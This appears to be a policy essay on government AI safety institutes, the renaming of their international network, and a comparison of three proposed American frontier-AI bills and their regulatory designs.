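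The British start-up model barely spread. None of the six founders combined an outside investor as chair, special pay and a budget on the British scale. Canada promised C$50 million over five years, which per year is roughly a twelfth of what the UK institute spends. Most of the later founders used existing bodies, such as a technical agency, a state laboratory or a network of universities. Their institutes therefore look more like the American one, which began inside NIST. But these governments usually organise research this way, so the resemblance doesn't show that they copied the US.

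Regular testing of unreleased models, the main activity of the London and Washington institutes, doesn't seem to have spread much either, judging by what the later institutes have published. One reason may be that each extra tester is worth less to a developer. Suppose, for illustration, that every institute independently finds half of a model's serious faults. The first finds 50%, and the second raises the total to 75%. A seventh would add less than one percentage point but take as much of the company's time as the first. A newcomer therefore has a better chance of cooperation if it offers something London and Washington lack, such as people who can test a model in Malay or Telugu.

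At least one later institute has a stronger legal basis than the first two, those of Britain and the United States. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for a safety institute by name, a step British and American legislators have discussed but not taken. The protection is modest, because the act lets the science minister run such an institute but doesn't make it a regulator.

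Copying also affects how much we can learn about imprinting from these bodies. In the 1880s the statistician Francis Galton objected to a study that compared customs across many societies, because societies that had borrowed a custom from each other were not separate cases. Similarly, if six institutes copied voluntary access from Britain, their experience is closer to one case than to six. If they each adopted it independently because they lacked a law, they are separate cases, but they show the effect of continuing pressure rather than imprinting.

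### The international network and the word "safety"

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. The members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Australia and Kenya had no institute when they joined.

The network's most concrete work has been joint testing, in which several institutes run the same tests and compare their methods. The American, British and Singaporean members led the first exercise, which tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on its general academic knowledge, its tendency to make up answers, and its performance in different languages. Later exercises covered safeguards in ten languages and then AI agents. With open models, the network didn't depend on Britain's or America's access agreements.

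In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The British institute had dropped "safety" from its name that February and the American one in June, so the network may have followed its two most prominent members.

But the word "safety" had begun to disappear earlier. Britain called its 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit, while the next two were the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a general shift in international meetings from safety and governance towards sovereignty, investment and adoption. A change of mood among governments could have caused all three renamings without one leading to another.

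Australia is a problem for that explanation. It was a member of the network and announced an "AI Safety Institute" in late November 2025, weeks before the network dropped the word "safety". Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada had also kept the word. If members had generally turned against it, at least some of these governments would probably have dropped it at home.

More likely, the network needed a name that the US and British governments could accept. A Commerce Secretary who had just taken "safety" out of the American institute's title would not have wanted it back through an international body, and "measurement" is the kind of word NIST uses about itself. Dropping "institutes" also made practical sense, because the EU's member is an office and Kenya had no institute. All this is inferred from dates and vocabulary, so it should carry only moderate weight.

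The new name describes the joint exercises fairly well, since they had always been about how to measure models consistently, even when the network had "safety" in its title. As with the British institute, the name changed more than the technical work did.

### Three American bills

A new American regulator would be a stronger test, because Congress could give it powers that no existing institute has. Three proposals, none of them law, were under discussion in early December 2026. Their drafters have borrowed from existing bodies and from one another.

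The oldest grew out of the Great American AI Act, a long discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June. The draft drew on several earlier bills, including one that had circulated in Congress for years. That bill would have established the US institute in law under a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Commerce Secretary had chosen the institute's leader since its founding, and the bill would have kept that arrangement.

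On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part about frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes the seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress on any subject. The bill would set requirements that grow with the size of the developer, including independent audits, incident reports and "model cards" (standard descriptions of a model) (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

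Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, comes from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November and then a discussion draft. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

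| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Home of the regulator** | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| **Who tests models** | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **Control over release** | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval first | Models must meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary can block release |
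| **Stronger state laws** | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| **Party support** | Democratic | Democratic | Two Democrats and one Republican |

All three drafts keep the regulator in the Commerce Department, though nothing about AI requires this. The department's main business is trade and economic growth, and Congress could have chosen the energy department, which has long experience of nuclear weapons, or an independent commission like the one for nuclear power. The Biden administration put the US institute in Commerce in 2023 because NIST was there. Keeping the regulator there looks more like path dependence than an imprint, because three years later Commerce has the government's unclassified testers and the agreements with companies, which make it the easiest place to add powers.

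The July version of the FRONTIER Act contains a smaller but clearer case of copying. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later substantial modifications (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Reaching that total would take about nine and a half months with 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second. President Biden used the same number in his October 2023 order on reporting safety tests, when it was above the estimated total for any existing model. That order is no longer in force, but California adopted the number in its 2025 law on frontier developers, and South Korea's rules and this bill later used it too.

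The American threshold of 10²⁶ training operations began as a judgement about the models of 2023. It was not the only sensible choice, since the EU chose 10²⁵ after its own discussions. But the American figure has become a convention, and lawmakers now have a good reason to repeat it, because developers already have to work out which of their models exceed it under California law.

### What the drafts settle, and what they leave open

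The bills differ most from the 2023 institutes in their mission. The stated purpose of the U.S. House of Representatives' July bill, *The FRONTIER Act*, is "Federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier artificial intelligence". The SAFE AI Act, short for "Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations", even brings back the word that Lutnick removed. But it would give some of its new powers to the US institute. Unless Congress also repealed the institute's 2025 tasks, the same body would police American developers and defend them against foreign regulation, a sharper conflict than the early FAA's.

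The SAFE AI Act would require the biggest change in staffing. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it released them. Placing five evaluators in each of the six companies that signed the September accord would take 30 people, and the regulator would also need staff to write standards and read incident reports. To hire evaluators quickly, it would probably have to recruit from the same companies. The other two bills would require fewer government testers, but the government would still need people who understood the test results well enough to challenge them.

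The sponsors have said much more about what companies must disclose than about what the regulator must publish. The SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from developers, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from Jacobs's office. Those duties would be useful, but they would not by themselves have prevented the halt of June 2026, when the missing reports were the government's own. Unless the final text includes a duty to publish test results, the first officials will decide whether to publish them, and the American practice so far has been to publish results for Chinese models.

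All three bills would change ties to companies, because developers could no longer decide whether the government has a say over a dangerous model. But the testers' position would differ between the bills. Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, much would depend on who chooses and pays the verification organisations. Bond ratings are a discouraging precedent for letting developers do both. The SAFE AI Act avoids this problem by using public employees, though embedded evaluators could still grow too close to the company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at one plant partly for this reason.

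The SAFE AI Act would also leave its first officials with the unusually hard decision of how to turn its terms into rules. Hashim and colleagues report that the institute could require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or the inputs used to develop them, and to maintain "meaningful human oversight". They think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Counting the chips in a training run is easier than agreeing how much more capable one model is than another, so officials might well start with limits on inputs. Later officials would then inherit the forms, staff and court cases that went with that choice, even if capabilities turned out to depend much more on better methods than on more chips.

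The revised FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive of the bills, sets no binding federal safety standards, so its first officials would have to decide without them when a model is dangerous enough to block. Their first few decisions would matter a lot, because every later developer would ask for the same treatment.

States may limit how far any federal founding choice spreads. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that in June 2025 a Senate committee was trying to stop states from regulating AI for ten years by tying the ban to broadband money. The Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1 the next month. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.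 If one of them passes in that form, California or New York could try a different design, and researchers could compare more than one American case.

Any of these bills would have to start again if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control Congress, which improves the chances of a strong bill, but President Trump could veto it.

The SAFE AI Act would also delay most of its measures by 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If the president signed it in mid-2027, the delayed measures would take effect around the end of 2028, just before a new president takes office. The outgoing administration would hire the first staff and draft the first standards, but its successor would be the first to enforce most of them.
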